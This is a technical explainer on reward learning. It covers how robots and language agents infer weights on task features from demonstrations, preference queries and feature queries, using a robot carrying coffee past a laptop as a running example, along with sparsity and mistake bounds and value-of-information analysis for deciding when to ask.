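# When an AI should ask which features matter before learning a reward

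## Rewards, features and the questions a learner can ask

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning and robotics in which a system works out what a person wants from what that person does, chooses or says. The system learns a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it fits the person's wishes, and can then look for the behaviour that scores highest. Engineers could in principle write the rule by hand, but Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as a case where this is difficult, because few people can state exactly how they trade off the different things they care about on the road.

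The teacher is the person, or in simulations the program, that supplies the evidence. A system can infer the reward from the teacher's behaviour, or it can ask the teacher which aspects of the task matter. Questions take up the teacher's time and attention. Inference takes less of both, but its errors can go unnoticed until the system is in use.

### A mug, a laptop and a person

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) includes experiments in which a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a seated person. A feature is a measurable aspect of a task that may matter to the teacher. The paper describes this task with four features: how upright the mug is, how high the arm is above the table, and the horizontal distances to the laptop and to the person. A good movement keeps the mug upright, stays low and gives both the laptop and the person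 some room.

The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wk·fk

Each f is the value of a feature, and each w is the weight that determines how much that feature counts and in which direction. A positive weight on distance from the laptop rewards keeping away from it, and a negative weight on height penalises lifting the mug.

A trajectory is a complete movement, and its reward is the sum of the rewards at the points along it. The trajectories in the experiments had 21 points, but the illustrative example below uses three to keep the arithmetic short. Path A goes straight across, passing 10 centimetres from the laptop. Path B goes around the laptop, which brings the mug nearer the person and a little higher. It also tips the mug by about 26 degrees at the midpoint (0.9 on a scale where 1 is vertical).

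| Feature | Weight | Path A | Path B | Effect on B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | 4 | 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 | 1.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.9 | −0.4 |
| Height (m) | −1 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Distance to laptop (m) | 3 | 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.7 | +1.8 |
| Distance to person (m) | 1 | 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.5 | 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.1 | −0.4 |
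| **Reward** | | **17.5** | **18.4** | **+0.9** |

Path B scores 0.9 higher than path A. If the laptop weight drops to zero and the other weights stay the same, path A scores 0.9 higher, 14.2 to 13.3. A learner with only that weight wrong would carry coffee within a hand's breadth of the keyboard but handle the rest of the task properly.

### Inferring the weights

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, which are examples of the teacher carrying out the task. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and learns behaviour from it.) For example, the teacher might guide the arm by hand along path B, and the learner then looks for weights that make path B a sensible choice.

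Many sets of weights will pass that test. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treated as a key difficulty the fact that a large set of reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) points out the extreme case, a reward with every weight at zero. All behaviour is then equally good, so whatever the teacher did was optimal.

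People also make mistakes, and a learner that took every demonstration as perfect would fit its weights to slips of the hand. The usual remedy is a noisy-choice model. It treats the teacher as picking one option from a set, with better options exponentially more likely:

P(choice) = exp(beta·R(choice)) / sum of exp(beta·R(option)) over all options

Beta is the rationality parameter, a number for how reliably the teacher's behaviour follows the reward. At beta = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as beta grows without limit, the probability that the teacher picks the best option approaches 1. With the weights in the table and only the two paths to choose from, the teacher picks path B 71% of the time at beta = 1 and 99% of the time at beta = 5.

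Jeon, Milli and Dragan showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) that one formula covers most kinds of evidence about a reward, which differ in the set of options the teacher chooses from. A demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories the teacher could have produced, while a preference query asks the teacher to choose between two given behaviours. A demonstration therefore tends to rule out more reward functions than a single comparison, but the learner has to guess what the teacher's alternatives were and may guess wrong. For example, a teacher who cannot twist a robot's arm around a laptop may demonstrate a worse path because they couldn't produce a better one.

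In Ziebart and colleagues' version, which fits weights to demonstrations, the learner starts with some weights and computes the feature totals they would produce on average. It compares these with the totals in the demonstrations and adjusts the weights until the two match. If the demonstrated paths add up to 1.7 metres of laptop distance and the current weights would produce 1.3, the learner raises the laptop weight. Ziebart and colleagues applied this method to the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and inferred how averse the drivers were to each kind of turn and each mile of each type of road, expressed in seconds.

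A learner that matches the totals does as well as the teacher in the situations the teacher showed, even if its weights are wrong. Abbeel and Ng built their method on this fact. The weights start to matter when the laptop moves. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argue in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function lets the learner compute new behaviour for a changed environment, which a copied movement does not.

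Their other contribution was to stop looking for one best set of weights. The learner holds a belief, a probability for each possible set, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(what the teacher did | w)

Suppose the learner is sure of everything in the mug task except the laptop weight, which it thinks is equally likely to be 3 or 0. It shows paths A and B to a teacher with beta = 1, who picks B. That answer has probability 0.71 if the weight is 3 and 0.29 if it is 0, so the learner's belief that the weight is 3 rises from 50% to 71%. A second, independent choice of B raises it to 86%. If the learner had assumed beta = 5, the first answer alone would have raised it to 99%.

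The choice of beta therefore matters. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a robot that wrongly assumes a person is rational when giving demonstrations, and so infers the reward poorly. A robot that has learned a separate beta for each type of feedback can anticipate the bad demonstrations and ask for comparisons instead. Beta also multiplies every weight, so doubling all the weights has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling beta. Learners have to fix the scale, for instance by capping the overall size of the weights.

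Repeating the same preference query can't distinguish between weights that give the same total reward, because the teacher's choice depends on that total. Suppose a teacher doesn't care about the laptop but wants the coffee brought within reach, with a weight of −3.5 on distance to the person. This teacher also prefers path B by exactly 0.9. Even if the learner shows A and B a hundred times, it can't distinguish this teacher from the one who is worried about the laptop. It has to show a different pair or ask a different kind of question.

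### Kinds of question

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) sorts the questions a robot can ask a teacher into three types. Later work on reward learning adds a fourth, the preference query.

In a label query, the robot carries out a movement and asks whether it did the task correctly. The teacher can answer quickly, but a "no" is hard to use because it applies to the whole trajectory, when only the second half may have been wrong. In a demonstration query, the robot sets up a starting situation, such as placing the mug right behind the laptop, and asks the teacher to do the whole task from there.

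A feature query asks about a feature itself. The idea came from document classification, where a program can ask whether a certain word is a strong sign of a certain category, which spares a person from reading and labelling documents one by one. This works because people understand words. A robot's features are often joint angles and coordinates, which are harder for people to interpret, but Cakmak and Thomaz note that a robot can use its body to show what it means. For example, it can hold a mug at an angle and ask whether to keep it like that. They derived four forms of feature query from the questions people asked while learning tasks from videos.

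| Form | Example for the mug | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| Does f matter? | "Does the distance to the laptop matter?" | Whether the weight is zero |
| Must f equal this? | "Does the mug have to be exactly upright?" | Whether other values are out of bounds |
| May f equal this? | "May I pass 20 centimetres from the laptop?" | Whether one particular value is acceptable |
| What may f be? | "How high may I lift the mug?" | The whole range of acceptable values |

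Only the first form is about a weight, and the answer doesn't determine the weight's sign or size. Someone who fears being scalded and someone who wants to be handed the coffee will both say that distance to the person matters, but their weights have opposite signs. The other three forms are about permitted values, which are awkward to express in a weighted sum. If the weight on distance to the laptop is positive, 80 centimetres always scores higher than 40. But a teacher who says that anything beyond 20 is fine has described a threshold, and the learner needs a new feature (distance, counted only up to 20 centimetres) to represent it.

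A fifth question mixes two of the types. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, show the teacher two trajectories, ask which one they prefer, and then ask which feature was most responsible for the preference. For paths A and B, the teacher would name the laptop, whose contribution of 1.8 is by far the largest. This question would have distinguished the two teachers above immediately, since the one waiting for coffee would have named the distance to the person. Basu and colleagues use these answers in the same Bayesian update as the choices. In principle, the update can use answers to any question, provided someone can write down how likely each answer is under each set of weights.

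### Unknown weights, neglected features and missing features

A learner can be ignorant about a feature in more than one way, and the right question depends on which it is.

The mildest case is a feature that is on the learner's list but has an uncertain weight. The learner represents this uncertainty as a spread-out belief over possible weights, and almost any kind of further evidence will narrow it. Well-chosen preference queries provide such evidence.

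Neglect is more likely to mislead the learner. Suppose the teacher concentrates on keeping the mug level, and the arm passes the laptop at 10 centimetres, then 40, then 25. A standard learner infers from this scatter that distance from the laptop has a low weight. The teacher may indeed be indifferent to the laptop, or may have been too occupied with guiding a heavy arm to attend to it. Merker and colleagues model this by giving each feature its own beta, which is close to zero for a feature the teacher did not attend to. Because each beta appears in the model only as a multiplier of its feature's weight, demonstrations alone cannot separate neglect from indifference. A feature is underspecified if it matters but the teaching so far provides little information about it, and the learner's belief about such a feature may look settled while being wrong.

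Later in the year, the same three researchers used the mug task again in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), which sorts the features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. The irrelevant features include the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker also on the table. The robot tells the teacher which feature is underspecified and then asks a preference query, so the kinds of question can be used together.

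In the worst case, the feature is not on the learner's list. Suppose there is a page of handwritten notes on the table, which a single drip would ruin, and the robot has no feature for the distance to it. The learner will treat the teacher's detours round the notes as noise or attribute them to the laptop. None of the four forms of feature query can help, because each requires a feature f that the learner already has. Both papers on the mug task assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) observes that existing Bayesian methods for learning preferences generally take the features as known in advance. Some robots can at least detect that their features fail to explain what a person is doing, which is a reason to ask a broader question.

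### Clarification questions from language agents

Language agents, which are language models that act by using software tools, face a similar choice between guessing and asking. Their instructions come in words and often leave things open, which the agent can ask about with a clarification question. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the agent is meant to ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its later use of tools.

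*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method for removing information from well-specified tasks to test agents, divides what can be missing into four groups: the goal, the constraints, the inputs and the context. Some of the resulting questions are effectively feature queries. An agent told to book a reasonable flight has to ask "What's your budget?", which has the form "what may f be?". An agent told to list the top customers has to find out whether to rank them by revenue or by number of purchases. Other questions have no counterpart in the mug task. If the instruction says to use the latest dataset, the agent needs to know which file that is, and a file name is not something to weigh in a trade-off.

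The larger difference is that the agent in Pu and colleagues' work doesn't learn a reward function from the answer that it could apply when circumstances change. It uses the answer to continue its task and is scored on whether it finishes. "Underspecified" also describes a request that lacks information the agent needs, whereas in reward learning it describes a feature that the teaching failed to cover. Results about language agents therefore apply only partly to feature queries. They are evidence of whether a system notices a gap and decides to ask about it, but much weaker evidence of how well an answer would determine a weight.

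Work on personalising a model's replies comes closer. *PrefDisco* (2025) describes two users who want a medical explanation and care about the same two attributes, empathy and technical jargon, but weight them differently. At each turn the model either asks about one attribute or stops and answers. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), the assistant also asks about one criterion at a time, and the user may reply that it makes no difference. One question thus covers both "does f matter?" and "what may f be?". Asking about relevance is worthwhile here because each task has 20 to 30 possible criteria and the average user cares about two to four. After the questions, a language model writes the reply from a profile of the user's preferred values. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a model asks questions such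 as whether the user enjoys articles about health and wellness, then predicts the user's choices from the transcript, without building a profile.

Handa and colleagues' system, OPEN, is an exception because it does learn weights. A language model lists ten features of news articles, such as whether the article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. A Bayesian learner then picks the most informative comparison between two combinations of features, the language model puts it into plain words, and the user's choice updates a weight for each feature. These are technically preference queries, but the user compares named features as well as examples, and the language model supplies the list of features instead of an engineer.

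## Theory: what demonstrations cannot reveal and how much naming features helps

A learner can usually estimate a feature's weight more accurately by collecting more demonstrations. Neglected features are an exception because of how the noisy-choice model works.

### Indifference and neglect produce the same demonstrations

With a separate beta for each feature, as Merker and colleagues propose, the probability of a demonstrated trajectory is

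P(trajectory) ∝ exp(beta1·w1·f1 + beta2·w2·f2 + ...)

where each f is the feature's total along the trajectory. Writing c for each product beta·w turns this into exp(c1·f1 + c2·f2 + ...). The number that scales the probabilities to sum to 1 is a sum of the same expressions over all trajectories, so it also depends only on the products. Two teachers with the same products therefore produce any given demonstration with the same probability. A teacher who attends to the laptop but doesn't care about it has a product of 1·0 = 0. A teacher who cares with a weight of 3 but isn't attending has a product of 0·3 = 0.

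Suppose beta is 1 on the other three features in the earlier example of the two mug paths. When the laptop product is zero, path A scores 0.9 higher than path B, so both teachers choose A 71% of the time. If the learner starts at 50:50 between indifference and neglect, a demonstration of path A multiplies both probabilities by 0.71, and a demonstration of path B multiplies both by 0.29. The belief therefore stays at 50:50, even after a hundred demonstrations.

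The demonstrations do rule out a teacher who both cares about the laptop and attends to it, since that teacher would choose path B 71% of the time. If seven of ten demonstrations take path A, this teacher becomes about 37 times less likely than either of the other two. The learner grows confident that the product is near zero but does not learn which of the two numbers makes it so.

Suppose the robot asks "Does the distance to the laptop matter?" and the teacher answers correctly 90% of the time. A "yes" has probability 0.9 if the distance matters and 0.1 if it doesn't, so one "yes" moves the robot's belief from 50:50 to 90:10. The answer doesn't determine the size of the feature's weight, so Merker and colleagues' robot names the neglected feature and then asks for new demonstrations.

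A carefully built preference query can also separate the two teachers. The robot could show two paths that are identical except that one passes 60 centimetres further from the laptop at a single point. With a weight of 3 and a beta of 1, the teacher picks the more distant path 86% of the time, while an indifferent teacher picks it half the time. One such choice moves the robot's belief to 63:37, and four in a row move it to roughly 90:10. This assumes that the teacher notices the laptop while comparing the paths, although the query never mentions it.

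Partial neglect causes a milder version of the problem. A product of 0.3 could come from a weight of 3 with a beta of 0.1, or from a weight of 0.3 with a beta of 1. Since beta can't be negative in this model, the learner at least gets the sign of the weight right.

### New environments and simpler explanations

Moving the laptop helps only if it makes the teacher start paying attention to it. With a separate beta for each feature, a new laptop position changes f, but the product is still zero if the teacher still ignores the laptop. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that observing behaviour under the same reward in two suitably different environments is typically enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant. But this theorem is about the standard model, in which one level of randomness applies to the whole reward.

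So the conclusion depends on the assumed model of the teacher. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models, and exactly how far a teacher can depart from a model before the learner draws faulty conclusions about the reward.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves the most general result of this kind. The paper models a person as a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. An account in which the person wants nothing and behaves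 this way regardless is simpler than any realistic account of human biases. And if a realistic account fits, so does one that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the exact opposite and systematically acts against it.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions about people that it can't derive from observation. One is that beta is never negative, which rules out people who act against their own goals. A feature query still requires assumptions, because an answer is also behaviour. But the learner no longer has to assume that the teacher attended to everything. It assumes instead that the teacher's statements about what matters are mostly right, which is often easier to believe.

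### Counting what there is to learn

Suppose a task has 20 candidate features and exactly 3 of them matter. There are 20·19·18/6 = 1,140 possible sets of three. Ten error-free yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2^10 = 1,024 sets, so the learner needs at least 11 answers in the worst case. Identifying the right set takes log2(1,140), or about 10.2, bits of information.

Asking about one feature at a time may take 19 questions, whereas 11 are enough if each splits the remaining possibilities about evenly. The answer to "Does f matter?" is "no" for 17 of the 20 features, so it carries only 0.61 bits on average. "Does any of these four matter?" is a much better first question, because it splits the 1,140 possible sets into 580 and 560. The open question "Which features matter?" is better still, because a single answer naming the three is enough. If yes/no answers are right only 90% of the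 time, each carries at most 0.53 bits, so the learner needs about 19 well-balanced questions instead of 11.

A preference query also has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. Judged only by the number of possible answers, a yes/no feature query therefore has no advantage over a preference query. An open question does have an advantage, because it has many possible answers.

By the same reasoning, demonstrations should be very informative, and with a perfect teacher they are. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, consider a learner that must find a hidden sequence of steps. Their measure of difficulty is the longest series of attempts in which the feedback on earlier attempts can still leave the value of the next one open. For 5 steps with 10 options each, and ignoring constants, the measure is:

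| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | 50 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | 5 |
| All the correct steps | constant |

An explanation of the error does far better than a bare score, and a full demonstration beats both. This result assumes that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that on average no false hypothesis fits it better than the truth. A teacher who neglects the laptop violates this assumption if the learner uses a single beta, because a laptop weight of zero then fits the demonstrations better than the true weight of 3.

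### Highlighting the words that matter

Counting shows what is possible in principle. *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback* (Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak, 2019) studies how much naming features helps a working algorithm. Its setting is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action, receives a noisy reward and tries to minimize regret, the total shortfall compared with always picking the best action. In the main example, a program recommends news articles and the user rates each one. The features are words, and the expected rating is a weighted sum of them.

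Let d be the number of features, k the number that matter and T the number of rounds. For a standard algorithm, regret grows like d√T. Oswal and colleagues let the user highlight words that influenced the rating, and with this extra feedback the regret grows like

k√T + 1/p²

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here p is the smallest probability that the user highlights a given relevant word when shown a random article. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the first term is a hundred times smaller than d√T.

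The algorithm keeps a list of highlighted words and gives weights only to those. In round t it shows a random article with probability 1/√t, to discover missing words, and otherwise shows the article that looks best given the words on its list. By round t it has shown about 2√t random articles, and it needs roughly log(k)/p of them to see every relevant word highlighted at least once. It therefore completes its list after a number of rounds proportional to 1/p², which explains the second term. From then on, it faces an ordinary bandit problem with k features. No algorithm could do much better, since even a learner that knows the relevant words from the start cannot avoid regret of order k√T.

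Oswal and colleagues also tested their algorithm on newsgroup posts, using words that people had marked as relevant in an earlier study, Poulis and Dasgupta's *Learning with Feature Feedback* (2017). It outperformed the standard algorithm with about 500 features, and its performance barely dropped with all 47,781. The standard algorithm needed too much computation to run at that size. Oswal and colleagues' algorithm also beat a simpler method that collects highlights for a fixed number of rounds before using them. The tests didn't include a method that assumes few features matter but gets no highlights, so they don't show how much of the gain requires a person's help.

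### One distinguishing feature for each mistake

In Oswal and colleagues' protocol, the user points out features that matter in general. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) ask only for a feature that separates two particular examples. The learner classifies animals and justifies each guess with an animal it has already seen. It might guess that a seahorse is a mammal because it is like a horse. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and gives a distinguishing feature, "lives in water". This feature has to separate the seahorse from the horse, but it doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, and it wouldn't, since whales live in water too.

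The protocol assumes that the examples fall into m groups, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish. All members of a group share a label, and for any two groups with different labels, a single feature is true of every member of one and false of every member of the other. The teacher always gives such a feature. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that their algorithm then makes at most m² mistakes, however many features exist. With 10 groups, the limit is 100 mistakes.

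The algorithm keeps a list of rules. Each rule belongs to one past example and consists of conditions that the teacher supplied. The proof counts those conditions:

1. Every mistake adds exactly one condition to the list. If a rule matched the new example and gave the wrong label, the rule gets an extra condition that excludes the example. If no rule matched and the default guess was wrong, the algorithm starts a new rule with one condition. The number of mistakes therefore equals the number of conditions.
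2. Each rule stays true of the whole group its example came from, because every condition separates that whole group from another one. An example from a group that already has a rule will match it, so the algorithm never starts a second rule for the same group. There are at most m rules.
3. An extra condition shuts out an entire group for good. A rule can shut out at most m − 1 other groups, so with its first condition it has at most m conditions.
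4. At most m rules with at most m conditions each gives at most m² conditions, and so at most m² mistakes.

The number of features is not a factor, because the teacher finds the separating features and the algorithm never has to search for them. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the algorithm on a dataset of 101 animals with 21 yes/no features. In the run they describe, it made 14 mistakes before classifying every animal correctly. The teacher was a program that picked a separating feature at random, and a person might have picked more useful ones.

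A NIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected that the protocol makes the user do all the work of building the model. Another pointed out that people like films for many different reasons, so the number of groups, m, could be large and m² mistakes prohibitive. The second objection has held up, since Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that every algorithm must make on the order of m² mistakes in the worst case. The bound's independence from the number of features is therefore valuable only when there are few groups.

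*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) drops the assumption about groups and gives the most extreme example of the gain. Each example is an infinite string of zeros and ones, and its label is the digit at one unknown position. With feature feedback, the learner makes one mistake, because the teacher's explanation names the position. With labels alone, an adversary can force a mistake in every round. The gap is far smaller if the number of positions is finite. With a million positions, a learner that always predicts the more common digit among the positions not yet ruled out makes at most 19 mistakes, since each mistake rules out at least half of them.

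### When the teacher makes mistakes

A teacher can call an irrelevant feature relevant or fail to mention a relevant one. The first error does limited harm in Oswal and colleagues' setting. If the user wrongly highlights k′ irrelevant words, regret grows like (k + k′)√T, so adding two wrong words to three right ones raises the main term by two thirds. Omission is much worse because, if the user never highlights a relevant word, p is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. The word stays out of the model, and the learner can keep incurring regret in every round.

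Suppose a robot asks about all 20 features one by one, 3 of them matter, and each answer is right 90% of the time. On average, 1.7 of the 17 irrelevant features get a "yes". If the robot deletes every feature that gets a "no", it has a 27% chance of deleting at least one of the three that matter. It does better to treat each answer as evidence that later behaviour can overrule.

Errors can do more damage when the learner builds rules on top of them. Dasgupta and Sabato considered what happens if the learner assumes that every answer is right and adds groups until everything fits. They constructed a case with a single true group in which this takes at least d + 1 groups, where d is the number of features. The mistake bound then depends on the number of features after all. Their own algorithm avoids this by waiting for repeated evidence before it adds a condition. Sabato (2022), in *Improved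 Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found a simpler fix, which is to delete any rule that reaches m conditions, because a sound rule never needs that many. With at most e erroneous rounds, this algorithm makes at most

m(m − 1) + m·e

mistakes. For 10 groups and 5 errors that is 140, compared with 915 for the 2020 algorithm if all the errors may involve the same feature.

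Each of the teacher's errors can still lead to as many as m further mistakes, and Bar Oz and colleagues show that an effect like this is unavoidable for some problems. Let D be the number of mistakes that the best algorithm makes with a perfect teacher. If the teacher makes e errors, a simple method that starts again whenever it exceeds D mistakes makes at most (e + 1)·D + e, and for some problems no algorithm does much better. In those problems, D explanations together reveal the answer but any smaller number reveals nothing, so one bad example can waste a whole series of explanations. When the teacher gives only labels, e errors mainly add to the total number of mistakes rather than multiplying it. Rich feedback therefore helps most when it is reliable, and errors in it can do more harm than errors in plain labels.

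### Assuming that few features matter, without asking

The strongest alternative to asking is to assume that most weights are zero and look for a small set of features that explains the teacher's choices. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) analyses this assumption, called sparsity, for preference queries. It uses a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features and a noisy-choice model like the one in the mug task. After n comparisons, the best method's error is of order d/n without the assumption, and of order k·log(d/k)/n when at most k weights are assumed to be nonzero.

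A learner told which k features matter can ignore the rest, so its error is of order k/n. The table gives the three rates for k = 3, omitting constants and the common factor 1/n.

| Learner | 20 features | 2,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no assumption | 20 | 2,000 |
| Assumes that few features matter | 5.7 | 19.5 |
| Knows which three matter | 3 | 3 |

Most of the saving comes from assuming that only a few features matter, which requires no work from the teacher. With 2,000 features, this assumption cuts the number of comparisons needed by a factor of about 100, and knowing which three features matter cuts it by a further factor of 6.5. With 20 features, as in a typical robot task, the further factor is only about 2. Comparing d√T with k√T therefore exaggerates what feature queries add, because d√T is the figure for a learner that doesn't make the assumption.

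The sparse method that reaches the best rate has to try every possible set of features, which means 1,140 fits for 3 features out of 20 but about 1.3 billion for 3 out of 2,000. The practical alternative penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes weights with little support to exactly zero. Yao and colleagues prove that this alternative comes close to the best rate if the features in the data aren't too strongly correlated. Without this condition, they guarantee only an error of order √(k·log(d)/n), so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many comparisons instead of twice as many.

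In their tests on language-model data, the sparsity penalty modestly improved reward models, which predict which of two replies people prefer. Accuracy rose by 0.9% when they trained the whole model and by at least 3% when they trained only the last layer. Sparsity works here, but a feature query doesn't, because the features in that last layer are 2,048 internal numbers of a language model and no teacher could say which of them matter.

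Sparsity helps less in bandit problems. *High-Dimensional Sparse Linear Bandits* (Hao, Lattimore and Wang, 2020) reports that when rounds outnumber features, the best general guarantee on regret is of order √(k·d·T), where d is the number of features, k is the number that matter and T is the number of rounds. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on d is unavoidable without further assumptions. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the factor in front of √T is 1,000 for the standard algorithm, 100 with sparsity and 10 with highlighted features, so highlighting lowers the bound tenfold compared with sparsity alone.

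When features outnumber rounds, Hao and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve regret of order (k·T)^(2/3), with almost no dependence on d, provided the available actions are varied enough to test all the features. For 3 relevant features and 100 rounds, this comes to about 45, against 30 for the k√T term with highlights. But if the user highlights each relevant word only 10% of the time, the 1/p² term adds 100 to that 30, and learning without highlights may be better. These figures ignore constants, so they are only a rough guide. The learner doesn't need to know in advance whether features will outnumber rounds, since *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) gives an algorithm that is optimal in both cases.

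### Where sparsity fails and an answer still helps

Correlated features are hard for any learner that only sees choices. Suppose the laptop is always right in front of the seated person, so the mug's distance to one equals its distance to the other in every comparison. A weight of 4 on the laptop and 0 on the person then predicts the same choices as 0 and 4, or 2 and 2. The penalty is the same for all three, because the absolute weights add up to 4 each time. Yao and colleagues' main error measure is also the same, because it covers only the comparisons in the data. The mistake shows up when someone moves the laptop to the other end of the table. If the teacher correctly says that the distance to the laptop doesn't matter, the only one of the three that still fits is 0 on the laptop and 4 on the person.

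Sparsity makes the problem of neglected features worse. If a teacher doesn't attend to the laptop, the product is near zero, and a sparse learner will set the laptop weight to exactly zero. It treats the lack of evidence as a sign of irrelevance, the error a feature query is meant to catch. The case for asking about features is therefore strongest when the data are misleading, since sparsity already provides much of the benefit when they are merely scarce.

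### From ratings and labels to trajectories

None of these bounds directly gives the number of demonstrations and feature queries a robot needs. Yao and colleagues' result is the closest, because a preference query about two trajectories fits their model once the learner adds up the features along each trajectory. But their model has one level of randomness for the whole choice, so it doesn't cover teachers who neglect some features but not others.

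The bandit results assume that the learner receives a numerical rating after every action and that bad actions count against it while it learns. A robot learning from demonstrations gets no ratings and is judged on how it behaves after learning. The user in Oswal and colleagues' protocol also volunteers features while reading, whereas a robot has to decide when to interrupt and what to ask.

The classification results apply even less directly to learning a reward. They use yes/no features and rules, while a reward trades off quantities against one another, and rules describe trade-offs badly. Suppose a movement is acceptable if it has at least three out of five desirable properties. A weighted sum can express this with five equal weights and a threshold. Dasgupta and colleagues' protocol, with only those five properties as features, needs 20 groups, 10 for each label. It then guarantees at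 most 400 mistakes, although five yes/no properties allow only 32 different cases.

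## Theory: weighing the value of an answer against its cost

A learner can gain from an answer and still do better not to ask, because the question takes up someone's time. Decision theory compares the cost of a question with its value of information, which is the expected improvement in the outcome from having the answer before acting:

value of a question = expected outcome of the best action after each possible answer − expected outcome of the best action now

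The first term is an average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The learner should ask a question when the answer's value exceeds its cost, with both measured in the same units.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot with the mug thinks there is a 30% chance that the distance to the laptop matters. A detour around the laptop means a loss of 2 in time and effort. Going straight across means no loss if the distance doesn't matter and a loss of 10 if it does, so the expected loss is 0.3·10 = 3. If the robot doesn't ask, it should take the detour and lose 2.

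With a perfect answer, the robot takes the detour only when the laptop matters. Its expected loss falls from 2 to 0.3·2 = 0.6, so the answer is worth 1.4. This equals the expected regret of always taking the detour without asking, since 70% of the time the detour is unnecessary and adds a loss of 2. *Act or Clarify* (2026) uses expected regret to explain when people ask for clarification and when they act without asking.

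Now suppose the teacher's answer is right 90% of the time.

| Answer | Probability | Chance that the laptop matters | Best action | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.34 | 79% | Detour | 2 |
| "No" | 0.66 | 4.5% | Straight across | 0.45 |

The expected loss is 0.34·2 + 0.66·0.45 = 0.98, so the answer is worth 1.02. The 10% error rate reduces the answer's value by about a quarter.

### When asking stops paying

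The value depends heavily on what the robot believes beforehand.

| Chance that the laptop matters | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an answer that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 1.28 |
| 30% | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0 |

An answer has value only if it can change what the robot does. If the robot starts with a 70% chance that the laptop matters, a "no" from the less reliable teacher lowers that chance to 21%. The detour is the better choice above 20%, so the robot would take it whatever the teacher said. The value of an answer peaks when the chance is 20%, where the two paths are equally good, although the robot is most uncertain about the laptop at 50%. If a question carries a penalty of 0.5, the robot should ask the less reliable teacher only when the chance is between about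 9.5% and 50%.

Higher stakes don't always make asking more worthwhile. Suppose the loss from hitting a laptop that matters is 100 instead of 10. If there is a 30% chance that the laptop matters, a perfect answer is still worth 1.4. An answer that is right 90% of the time is worth nothing, because the robot should take the detour whatever the teacher says. Even after a "no", the straight path has an expected loss of 4.5, compared with 2 for the detour. The teacher would have to be right more than 95% of the time for the answer to change the robot's choice. A safe fallback with a small loss therefore reduces the need to ask.

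*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard proof that the value of information, before subtracting the cost, is never negative, because the learner can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the same actions are available before and after the question, and that the learner has the right probabilities for the answers. A learner that trusts a bad teacher can do worse by asking. If the robot believes the answers are right 90% of the time but the teacher is guessing, its expected loss in the original example rises from 2 to 2.5.

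These figures are for one trip past the laptop. A robot that learns a reward function can reuse the answer, so five similar trips would justify a question with a cost of 5. A language agent that discards the answer after one task doesn't get this benefit.

### Choosing a question by volume removed or information gain

Many robot learners choose the question expected to narrow their belief about the weights the most, without considering actions or losses. They differ in how they measure that narrowing.

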